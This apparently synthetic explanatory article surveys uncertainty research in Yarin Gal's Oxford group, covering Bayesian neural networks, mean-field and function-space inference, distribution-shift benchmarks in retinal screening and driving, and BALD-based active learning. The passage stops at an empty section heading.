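# Uncertainty research by AIMS students and their colleagues in Yarin Gal's Oxford group

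## The Oxford group, its students and what they mean by uncertainty

Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning, leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. OATML works on theory and on applications in fields such as medicine, astronomy and autonomous driving. Much of that work concerns how people can tell when a machine learning system is likely to be wrong. Most such systems return an answer to every input, and the answer looks much the same whether it rests on thousands of similar training examples or on none. OATML's *Yarin Gal* profile credits him with tools that can inform users when the tools are "guessing at random".

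The group has pursued that aim in several settings. Tim G. J. Rudner and colleagues developed a way to put probabilities on the functions a neural network computes. Andreas Kirsch and colleagues built BatchBALD, which uses uncertainty to choose which examples people should label. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Gal published a method in *Nature* for detecting answers that a language model has made up.

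### AIMS and the other routes into the group

Rudner and Kirsch came to Gal through AIMS, Oxford's centre for doctoral training (CDT) in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, a four-year programme separate from OATML. In the first two terms, the centre's director and co-director supervise all the students, who take around 16 one-week courses with morning lectures and afternoon laboratory sessions. Students then complete two research projects of 10 to 12 weeks, one with a company and one with an Oxford academic. According to AIMS CDT, they do not choose a doctoral project and main supervisor until the start of the second year. Approved supervisors circulate possible projects every year, and students can also devise their own with a prospective supervisor.

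The short projects also let students try out supervisors. Nikitas Rontsis, a former student whom AIMS CDT quotes, said they were particularly useful for finding a suitable supervisor, and Jan Brauner, who went on to work with Gal, valued "the option to explore supervisors". Lisa Schut, by contrast, had already worked on projects in OATML under Gal before starting at AIMS.

AIMS CDT's *Our Students* lists Rudner and Lewis Smith in the 2017 intake, Kirsch and Panagiotis Tigas (spelled "Tigkas") in 2018, Brauner in 2019, Freddie Bickford Smith and Schut in 2020, and Shreshth Malik and Gunshi Gupta in 2021. AIMS students still join the group, and Yoav Gelberg and Yonatan Gideoni, both from the 2023 intake, are doctoral students there now. But most AIMS students go elsewhere in Oxford, many to robotics or computer vision, and plenty of Gal's students never belonged to AIMS.

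Farquhar took his doctorate under Gal in the Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to the OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* profile. Kuhn, a doctoral student in the group from 2021 to 2024, held a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford centre for research on large-scale risks to humanity. There is no training centre in the OATML's *Lorenz Kuhn* profile. Kossen was in the group from 2020 to 2024, supervised by Gal and the Oxford statistician Tom Rainforth. His programme is less clear, because AIMS does not list him and there is no other programme in the OATML's *Jannik Kossen* profile. AIMS students led the work on functions and on data selection, but none of Gal's three co-authors on the *Nature* paper is on the AIMS list.

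OATML currently lists Malik as a doctoral student, Bickford Smith as an associate doctoral member and Tigas as an associate senior research fellow. Rudner returned as a virtual speaker in October 2025, by then at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre.

### Why members saw this as safety work

Kuhn gave his reasons on the *Lorenz Kuhn* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He thought it plausible that people would develop highly capable AI systems in the near future, and likely that these systems would be more powerful than humans in some ways. If their aims diverged from human ones, he thought the outcome might be dangerous and hard to predict. When asked for relevant research, he listed uncertainty estimation in large language models, automatic evaluation of such models, and the study of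 how deep learning generalises.

The statement does not explain how one helps with the other. The most likely link is oversight, because people cannot check everything a capable system produces, and a reliable measure of uncertainty would show them where to look. Rudner, Farquhar and others had already tried a modest version of this in medicine. In that work, which OATML's *Tim G. J. Rudner* profile summarises, a network screens photographs of the retina for disease, and patients whose diagnosis is uncertain are referred to a human expert.

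Other members shared the broader concern about AI safety. Rudner lists it as a research interest, Kirsch lists "ethics and safety in AI", and Farquhar says on MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar* page that his main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm of catastrophic outcomes from artificial general intelligence. Although measuring uncertainty can expose errors caused by a lack of knowledge, it offers little protection against a system that computes the right answer and puts it to a bad use.

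### From one network to many

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and it ends with one fixed setting. A network that sorts images into classes outputs a probability for each class. A probability of 0.99 is based on only one setting of the weights, so it does not show that the classification is nearly certain. Many other settings would fit the training examples about as well, and on a new image some of them might give the same class a probability of 0.2. Because ordinary training keeps only one setting, users cannot see whether the others disagree.

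A Bayesian neural network keeps them. It carries a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. The distribution before training is the prior. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the settings that explain the training data *D* well, and the result is the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

A narrow posterior means that the data have ruled out most alternatives, and a broad one means that many remain in play. To predict the label *y* of a new input *x*, one averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice researchers draw a sample of *M* settings and average those:

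$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The posterior is hard to obtain because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible combination of what may be millions of weights. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) presented a way around this using dropout, a technique most practitioners already had. Gal co-wrote the paper while at Cambridge, where Zoubin Ghahramani supervised his doctorate, and much of the Oxford group's later work builds on it.

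Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. This makes the network less likely to rely too heavily on a few units, and so less likely to memorise its examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treated the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

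The mathematical reason for doing so is in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which proves that a network of any depth, with dropout before every layer of weights, is equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model, the deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one stacks several. Every network trained with dropout therefore already contained information about its own uncertainty, which users had been discarding. In regression and classification experiments, the method scored considerably better than the best existing methods on predictive log-likelihood, which penalises misplaced confidence.

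The method caught on because people could use it without redesigning or retraining their networks, and it needed only a few more runs per prediction. Its weakness is that it is an approximation. The proof shows which Bayesian model dropout approximates, but not how closely it does so for a given network, and randomly removing units can produce only certain patterns of variation in the weights. Experiments have to determine whether the spread of outputs grows when it should.

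### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that would remain however much data it was trained on. If a network that reads handwritten digits is given a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, another million training digits would not help much, because the ink itself is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. The same network would have this kind of uncertainty about a neatly written letter from an alphabet absent from its training data, and training on examples of that alphabet would remove it.

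The second case is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most real shifts are less extreme, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a self-driving car reaches a city with unfamiliar road signs. A good posterior should be most useful under distribution shift, because settings of the weights that give similar predictions on familiar inputs need not do so on unfamiliar ones.

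To put numbers on this, the group uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which turns the maximum of 1 bit into about 0.693 "nats" without changing anything of substance.) Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it covers doubt from both sources at once. A standard result of information theory separates them:

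$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; w \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of each model's own prediction, averaged over the posterior. The last is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which measures how much the plausible models disagree. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split for machine learning in 2018, and Lewis Smith (from the 2017 AIMS intake) and Gal with popularising it in the same year.

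A yes/no question shows what the split adds. The table gives four cases, with all entropies in bits.

| Probability of "yes" from the plausible models | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy of each model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half give 0.6, half give 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
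| All give 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, every plausible model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so disagreement between models contributes nothing. In the row below, the averaged prediction is again 0.5 and the total is again 1 bit, but each model gives one answer a probability of 0.99. Each model's entropy is therefore −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement. In the row with 0.6 and 0.4, the models favour opposite answers, but so slightly that almost all of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric.

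The averaged prediction alone is not enough to tell these three cases apart, although they call for different responses. More labels of the same kind do not help when every model gives 0.5, but when the models split between 0.99 and 0.01, a single label would almost settle which half to discard. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same 0.92 bits are also the information gain, the amount one expects to learn about the weights from seeing the true answer. The group's work on choosing training data starts from this interpretation.

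The distinction also explains two common mistakes. One is to look for epistemic uncertainty in the output of an ordinary network. Such a network has only one setting of the weights, so there are no other predictions to compare and the mutual information is zero by construction. The other is to treat high predictive entropy as a sign of unfamiliar data. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* that this mistakes familiar but ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones. The problem does not show up on the curated datasets commonly used as benchmarks, so the team introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with a long tail of ambiguous samples, to demonstrate it.

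Members of the group have since criticized this vocabulary. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue that researchers use the two terms for too many distinct quantities, and that the usual entropy measures can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure. They still consider those measures useful for guiding data collection.

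The bottom row of the table shows one way the measures can mislead. If every sampled model gives 0.99, total entropy is low and mutual information is zero. That is the right result when the training data have settled the question. But the models could also give identical results on an input unlike any of their training data, only because they share an architecture, a prior or a crude approximation to the posterior. Mutual information measures disagreement among the sampled models, so it reflects real ignorance only as well as those models cover the alternatives.

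## Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar data

Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to a constant. To turn it into actual probabilities, one has to divide by the probability of the training data averaged over the whole prior:

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The integral can't be calculated exactly because it covers every setting of the weights. Even 1,000 weights with two possible values each have about 10³⁰¹ settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which researchers often treat as the gold standard, moves through the space of weights and samples settings in proportion to their posterior probability. It needs so much computation that few people can use it on large networks. Variational inference needs far less, and the group has spent years working out how much accuracy it loses.

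### Variational inference and the mean-field assumption

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions *q*(*w*), usually Gaussians, and adjusts *q* until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The unknown *p*(*D*) does not depend on *q*, so it drops out of the optimisation. This leaves a quantity to maximise:

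$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(w) \,\|\, p(w))$$

The expectation term favours weights that fit the data, and the divergence term penalises *q* for moving away from the prior. Without the penalty, *q* would concentrate on the single best-fitting set of weights and the uncertainty would disappear.

Most applications also make the mean-field assumption, which treats the weights as independent:

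$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

Each weight gets its own mean and variance, and *q* does not represent how weights vary together. A layer connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, for which a mean-field Gaussian needs two million numbers, compared with about half a trillion for a Gaussian that includes every correlation.

The assumption is false for most networks. Suppose the data determine only that two weights multiply to 6. If one is 2, the other must be 3, and if one is 1, the other must be 6. Independent distributions cannot represent this dependence, so *q* either includes pairs that do not fit the data or concentrates around one pair and understates the uncertainty. The physicist David MacKay wrote in 1992 that such correlations made the approximation "no good", and many researchers later developed more elaborate approximations.

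### Whether depth can make up for it

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued in *Liberty or Depth* that the assumption matters much less in deep networks than people had thought. Users care about predictions, and a simple distribution over the weights of a deep network can produce a complicated distribution over its predictions.

The argument begins with a network that has no non-linear steps. Its layers then amount to multiplying matrices, and one can collapse them into a single product matrix. Take two entries of that matrix, *ab* and *ac*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are independent weights. Because both entries contain *a*, they vary together:

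$$\mathrm{Cov}(ab, ac) = \mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

With two layers, some pairs of entries share no weights and stay uncorrelated. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three or more layers of weights, every pair can be correlated. They also proved that three mean-field layers can reproduce the matrix variate Gaussian, a popular distribution with built-in correlations. They did not claim the stronger result that depth can imitate any set of correlations.

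Real networks have non-linear steps, but many of these are piecewise linear. Close to any given input, such a network still behaves like a product of matrices, so the correlation result carries over. The proof requires units that never output exactly zero. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, although the team expected the result to hold there in practice. A separate theorem covers regression with two hidden layers. If the second layer is wide enough, some mean-field distribution comes arbitrarily close to the true posterior's predictions, provided that the probability density of those predictions is continuous and never zero. The theorem does not show that variational inference will find that distribution.

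To fill this gap, the team ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the posterior, one with correlations and one without. Dropping the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. The results for the deepest networks are less reliable, since the test accuracy of the sampled ReLU networks fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten.

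For larger networks, the team compared published results on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset. Accuracy hardly depended on whether a method modelled correlations between weights. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, varied more. For SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to weights from the training run, leaving out correlations raised the average calibration error from 0.020 to 0.046 on one architecture and from 0.028 to 0.057 on another. Farquhar and colleagues called the difference marginal, but a doubling of the calibration error seems important in an argument about uncertainty. Of two other methods, the mean-field one, which ignores correlations, had the lower error, at 0.029 against 0.080.

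Foong, Burt and colleagues in Cambridge reached a less hopeful conclusion in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They distinguished two requirements: the chosen family of distributions must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and training must select it.

A network that has seen data in two separate clusters should be less certain in the gap between them. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the mean-field family itself cannot always represent this uncertainty. The team proved that along certain lines the variance of a mean-field network at a point in the gap cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, so low variance at both clusters forces low variance between them. Dropout has a similar limit when it isn't applied to the inputs. HMC on the same network showed greater uncertainty in the gap, so the approximations were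 at fault.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. Foong and colleagues proved that either approximation can then match any continuous mean and variance, a result similar to the Oxford theorem. But training did not produce these solutions. Deep networks often understated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help. When the team started from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, the network lost it during training, so the objective was at least partly responsible.

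Farquhar and colleagues replied that these were small regression problems with at most 16 input dimensions, and that the one-layer bound becomes very loose as dimensions are added. Both points are fair, but they do not show that training succeeds in large networks, where nobody has an exact posterior over functions for comparison. The two sides' proofs are compatible. Depth lets a mean-field network represent good uncertainty, but the evidence that training achieves this is mostly indirect.

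### Putting the prior on functions

Both teams judged a network's weights by the functions they produce. Rudner, Chen and colleagues built this criterion into the training objective in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

A prior over weights is hard to interpret. Giving every weight a standard Gaussian sounds modest, but Foong and colleagues calculated that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units it implies outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000, on data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A prior over functions can state directly what one wants, for example that predictions should be uncertain away from the training data. The new objective keeps the fit to the data and replaces the penalty with a divergence between distributions over functions:

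$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid f)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(f) \,\|\, p(f))$$

This divergence is never larger than the one between the weight distributions, so it is finite whenever that one is, but it is much harder to compute. A function has a value at every possible input, and the divergence equals the largest value one can obtain by comparing the two distributions of function values on any finite set of inputs. Even on one such set, the distribution of a non-linear network's outputs has no known formula when the weights are Gaussian.

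Rudner's team dealt with the outputs by linearising the network around the mean weights *m*:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; m) + J(x)\,(w - m)$$

Here *J*(*x*) measures how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, with mean *f*(*x*; *m*) and covariance *J*(*x*)*SJ*(*x*)ᵀ, where *S* is the covariance of the weights. The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. To reduce computation, the team applied this calculation only to the last layer and drew a single random sample for the earlier layers. The approximation is accurate only when the weights vary little, so the team used it for the penalty and made predictions with the original network.

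At each training step, the method samples a few sets of "context points" and takes the largest divergence among them, instead of searching over all possible sets of inputs. Because the prior is highly uncertain at these points, the penalty discourages the network from being confident there. The context points need no labels, but someone has to choose them, and the choice largely determines where the network will be uncertain. Rudner and colleagues described their estimate of the maximum as crude and acknowledged that the overall estimator is biased.

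The researchers tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For networks trained to classify clothing, the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the unfamiliar images were house numbers. For comparison, they also tested a deep ensemble, which is a handful of ordinary networks trained separately from different random starts.

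| Method | Clothing, then digits | CIFAR-10, then house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.870 | 0.947 |
| Dropout | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Function-space, plain single-colour context images | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| Function-space, related dataset as context | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.892 | 0.980 |

The best results came from related context data, with Japanese characters used for the clothing task and photographs of 100 other classes for CIFAR-10. With single-colour images instead, the method still beat the other single networks shown here on clothing, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better than an ordinary network. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing roughly what sort of unfamiliar data to expect. Using that knowledge is reasonable when it is available, as it may well be for a hospital with unlabelled scans from elsewhere,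 but this is different from recognising data that nobody anticipated.

### Retinal scans from another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) set a harder and more useful test than the easy task of telling clothing from digits. It used the retinal screening setting mentioned earlier, in which a doctor sees the uncertain cases. The task was to decide from a photograph whether a case of diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, was serious enough to refer to a specialist.

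To test a change of country, the team trained networks on 35,126 American images and evaluated them on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. To test a change of severity, they trained networks on 33,545 images with at most moderate disease and evaluated them on 3,524 severe or very advanced cases. They trained each method at least six times and ranked the images by predictive entropy. If the uncertainty estimates are good, performance on the remaining images should improve as the most uncertain ones go to a doctor.

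On American images, dropout was the best single-network method, and its accuracy rose from 90.9% to 97.4% when the doctor took half the cases. The table shows the results under the two shifts. AUROC is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one.

| Method | India, no referral | India, half referred | India, 70% referred | Severe cases recognised, no referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
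| Ordinary network | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 74.4% |
| Dropout | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 71.5% |
| Function-space inference | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.772 | 68.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 | 74.5% |

Before any referral, every method in the table scored higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. But as the doctor took more of the doubtful cases, the score on the remaining images fell for every method except mean-field inference, which had been among the weakest on American images. A hospital that checked only the standard measure, the score before referral, would have concluded that the system worked.

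The AUROC can also fall for a harmless reason, because at high referral rates a network has to refer cases that it had classified correctly. Accuracy is a useful check. With half the Indian cases referred, dropout's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.1%, a small gain given how many cases doctors would have to review.

Predictive entropy did not reveal the change of country either. When Band and colleagues used it to separate Indian images from American ones, the AUROC was 0.376 for dropout, 0.422 for function-space inference and 0.512 for mean-field inference. A score below 0.5 means that predictions were generally more certain on the unfamiliar images. The function-space method had scored 0.998 on clothing and digits, though the version Band and colleagues used kept a distribution over the last layer only.

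The pattern was different for severe cases, where function-space inference recognised fewer than an ordinary network and dropout recognised the most. Referral also worked. With half the cases referred, dropout reached 99.5% on the rest and the ordinary network 93.2%. Severe disease mostly shows stronger forms of signs the networks had already learned, which may be why the cases they were uncertain about were more often the ones they got wrong.

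The team repeated the comparison, this time using a small labelled sample from the new setting to tune each method but not to train the networks. Both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates improved significantly on the Indian images. Hospitals may gain more from labelling a few hundred local images than from a better approximation to the posterior.

### Unfamiliar roads

A car cannot always wait for an expert, so its software also has to act sensibly while it is unsure. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Given a scene *x* and a planned path *y*, each network *k* returns the log-probability that the expert would take that path. The variance of these scores across the ensemble measures disagreement, and so epistemic uncertainty.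 The planner then picks the path whose worst score is highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\, \min_{k}\, \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

In an unfamiliar scene, one network may give a high score to a path that leads off the road. The planner rejects that path if any other network scores it as very unlikely, and takes one to which every network gives an acceptable score. A milder version averages the networks' scores.

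The team trained the system in one simulated town and tested it on road layouts that town did not have. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

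The gain on unusual turns is within the margin of error, but the gains on hills and roundabouts are larger. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, the ensemble's variance, which measures disagreement among its members, was a useful warning sign four seconds before the crash, while the single network's own score was not.

Even so, the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabouts. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that hands control to the expert when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, but the method needed many of them and tended to forget what it had learned before. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available and never distracted, whereas a human driver with four seconds' notice may be unavailable or distracted.

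### When a better posterior does not help

Much of this research assumes that a closer approximation to the true posterior would behave better on unfamiliar data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this assumption with HMC in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They found that Bayesian networks close to the exact posterior could do worse than ordinary networks under covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not.

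Suppose, for example, that one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel always multiply zero, so the data contain no information about them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a new camera adds some noise to that pixel, each sampled network multiplies the noise by different random weights, and the predictions get worse. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these unused weights to zero, so the noise does no harm.

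The Bayesian calculation is correct here given its prior, but the prior is wrong for the problem because, under it, large weights on an empty corner are perfectly plausible. This supports Rudner's emphasis on choosing priors for the functions they imply, and it weakens the case for pursuing the exact posterior for its own sake. It may also help explain why rough approximations have held up so well. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) used HMC runs on a 20-layer image network to show that ensembles and variational inference can both misrepresent the true posterior, but ensembles often come closer than more advanced methods.

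Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that the epistemic uncertainty of ensembles can collapse as their networks grow, and proposed that a large network already acts like an ensemble of smaller ones.

The effect is easiest to see with explicit ensembles. In the earlier yes/no question, the plausible networks split between 0.99 and 0.01, and the mutual information was 0.92 bits. If each model is instead a large ensemble of those networks, every model predicts about 0.5, so the models agree and the mutual information falls almost to zero. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but nearly all of it now looks aleatoric.

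Kirsch observed this collapse in ensembles of ensembles, and a similar one in single networks, from simple ones to large image models, as they became wider. Low disagreement between large models is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. However, Kirsch could recover epistemic uncertainty by splitting a larger model into diverse sub-models and comparing them.

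## Using uncertainty to choose training data

Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset. A hospital may hold millions of scans, but a specialist has to read each one before a network can learn from it. Active learning uses the model to choose which examples a person should label. Engineers train the model on a few labelled examples and use it to score every unlabelled one. A person then labels the example with the highest score, and engineers retrain the model. They repeat these steps until the model is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

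Predictive entropy is a poor score for this purpose, because it is high for ambiguous images whose labels teach the model little. BALD, the score that much of the group's work starts from, subtracts the ambiguity:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[p(y \mid x, D)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]$$

This is the mutual information from the earlier yes/no table, or the expected information gain about the weights.

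*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 to value experiments by their expected information gain. MacKay applied it to choosing training data in 1992. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) made the calculation practical and named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

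Computing the information gain directly requires a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate, or 100,000 posteriors for 10,000 images and ten classes. Because mutual information is symmetric, Houlsby's team could instead measure the entropy of the label, which needs only the current posterior. They used Gaussian processes. In 2017, Gal, Riashat Islam and Ghahramani applied BALD to image networks, using dropout to sample plausible models.

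### Scoring a batch jointly

Retraining a large network after every label is slow, and so is calling a specialist back for each scan. Engineers therefore request labels in batches, most simply by taking the highest-scoring images. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) pointed out that adding up individual scores double-counts information that the images share.

Suppose the pool contains two copies of an image to which half the plausible models give a "yes" probability of 0.99 and half 0.01. Each copy scores 0.92 bits, as in the table, so the pair scores 1.84. But there are only two camps of models, and finding out which is right cannot be worth more than 1 bit. BatchBALD measures the information that all the labels in the batch would give together:

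$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b; w) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H(y_i \mid w)$$

Each camp gives its favoured answer to both copies with probability 0.99², or 0.9801. Averaged over the two camps, the probability is 0.4901 for "yes" twice, 0.4901 for "no" twice, and 0.0099 for each of the two mixed results. The entropy of this distribution is about 1.14 bits. Subtracting the models' own entropy of 0.08 bits per copy leaves a joint gain of 0.98 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.06 bits to the first copy's 0.92.

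One copy could instead be replaced with a different image, on which half of the models give 0.8 and half 0.2, in a split unrelated to the one between the camps. This image scores only 0.28 bits on its own, but the new pair scores 1.20 bits jointly. The joint score therefore ranks the more varied pair above the two copies, even though each copy has a higher single score than the new image.

There are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten images from 10,000, so Kirsch and colleagues built the batch greedily, repeatedly adding the image that most raised the joint information score. This score has diminishing returns, meaning that an image never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one contained in it. The greedy batch is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the trained network.

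The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation, because ten images with ten classes have ten billion combinations of labels. The team calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. They also had to switch off the same dropout units for every image, since otherwise the calculation would miss the connections between labels.

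The table gives the median number of labels needed over six runs, with batches of ten. CINIC-10 is a set of small photographs from two sources. The team started from a pretrained network for this dataset.

| Dataset and target accuracy | BALD, highest single scores | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 90% | 120 | 90 |
| Handwritten digits, 95% | 250 | 200 |
| CINIC-10, 59% | 1,330 | 1,170 |

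BatchBALD needed 20–25% fewer labels than BALD on digits and 12% fewer on photographs. The difference was larger when the team tripled the digit dataset by adding slightly noisy copies. BALD then did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still performed well.

### Random sampling by score

Two years later, Kirsch and some of the same colleagues undercut the case for the expensive calculation. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, kept the single BALD scores but drew the batch at random, with probabilities that rise with the score *s*:

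$$p(i) \propto s_i^{\beta}$$

Setting β to 0 makes every image equally likely to be chosen, while a very large β selects the highest scorers. The method draws at random because current scores only roughly predict later ones. When the team added digits to the training set one at a time, the images that began in the top 1% tended to rank low after about 50 additions, because the model had by then learned from similar ones. Random draws spread the batch over many promising images without measuring how similar they are.

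For a pool of 10,000 images, BatchBALD took 566 seconds to choose a batch of 10 and more than eight hours to choose 500, while random sampling took 0.2 seconds for either. On a dataset of digits with repeated copies, sampling did almost as well as BatchBALD with β = 1, and better with β tuned to 8. The tuned result is less useful in practice, because people short of labels rarely have enough to spare for tuning. On traffic-camera images, sampling matched BADGE, another method that needs a lot of computation to choose varied batches.

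The team found no case in which sampling did worse than taking the top-scoring points. The journal version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), examines when the more computationally demanding methods perform well enough to justify the extra computation. BatchBALD's account of double counting is still correct, but on this evidence a little randomness avoids most of the harm that double counting causes.

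### Measuring the gain on predictions

BALD and BatchBALD both choose data for the information it gives about a model's weights, but most users care only about the model's predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model has to predict a function for inputs between 0 and 1, but all the candidate measurements are far from that interval. As the measurements become more numerous and more distant, their BALD score grows without limit, while the information they give about the function on the interval falls to zero.

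The team's alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It averages over target inputs *x*\*, drawn from the distribution on which the model will have to make predictions:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\, I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*, D)$$

EPIG uses the mutual information between the candidate's label *y* and the target's label *y*\*. For the image that divides the models into two groups, EPIG is zero if both groups make the same predictions for every target, even though the image's label still carries 0.92 bits about the weights. If the groups' predictions differ on every target in the same way as on the image, its EPIG is about 0.86 bits. The targets need no labels, so a hospital could use as targets scans that privacy rules prevent it from sending to annotators. EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification, because each candidate has to be compared with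 many targets.

On a synthetic problem with 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random choice. It got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more odd examples and BALD tends to select them. EPIG did well on the same pool. On three standard datasets, each tested with a neural network and a random forest, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

Among the image tests, the difference was clearest when the model had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage even when the team drew the targets from the pool, using no special knowledge of the task. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, credits the underlying idea to MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 alongside information gain about the weights.

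### The bias that chosen data introduce

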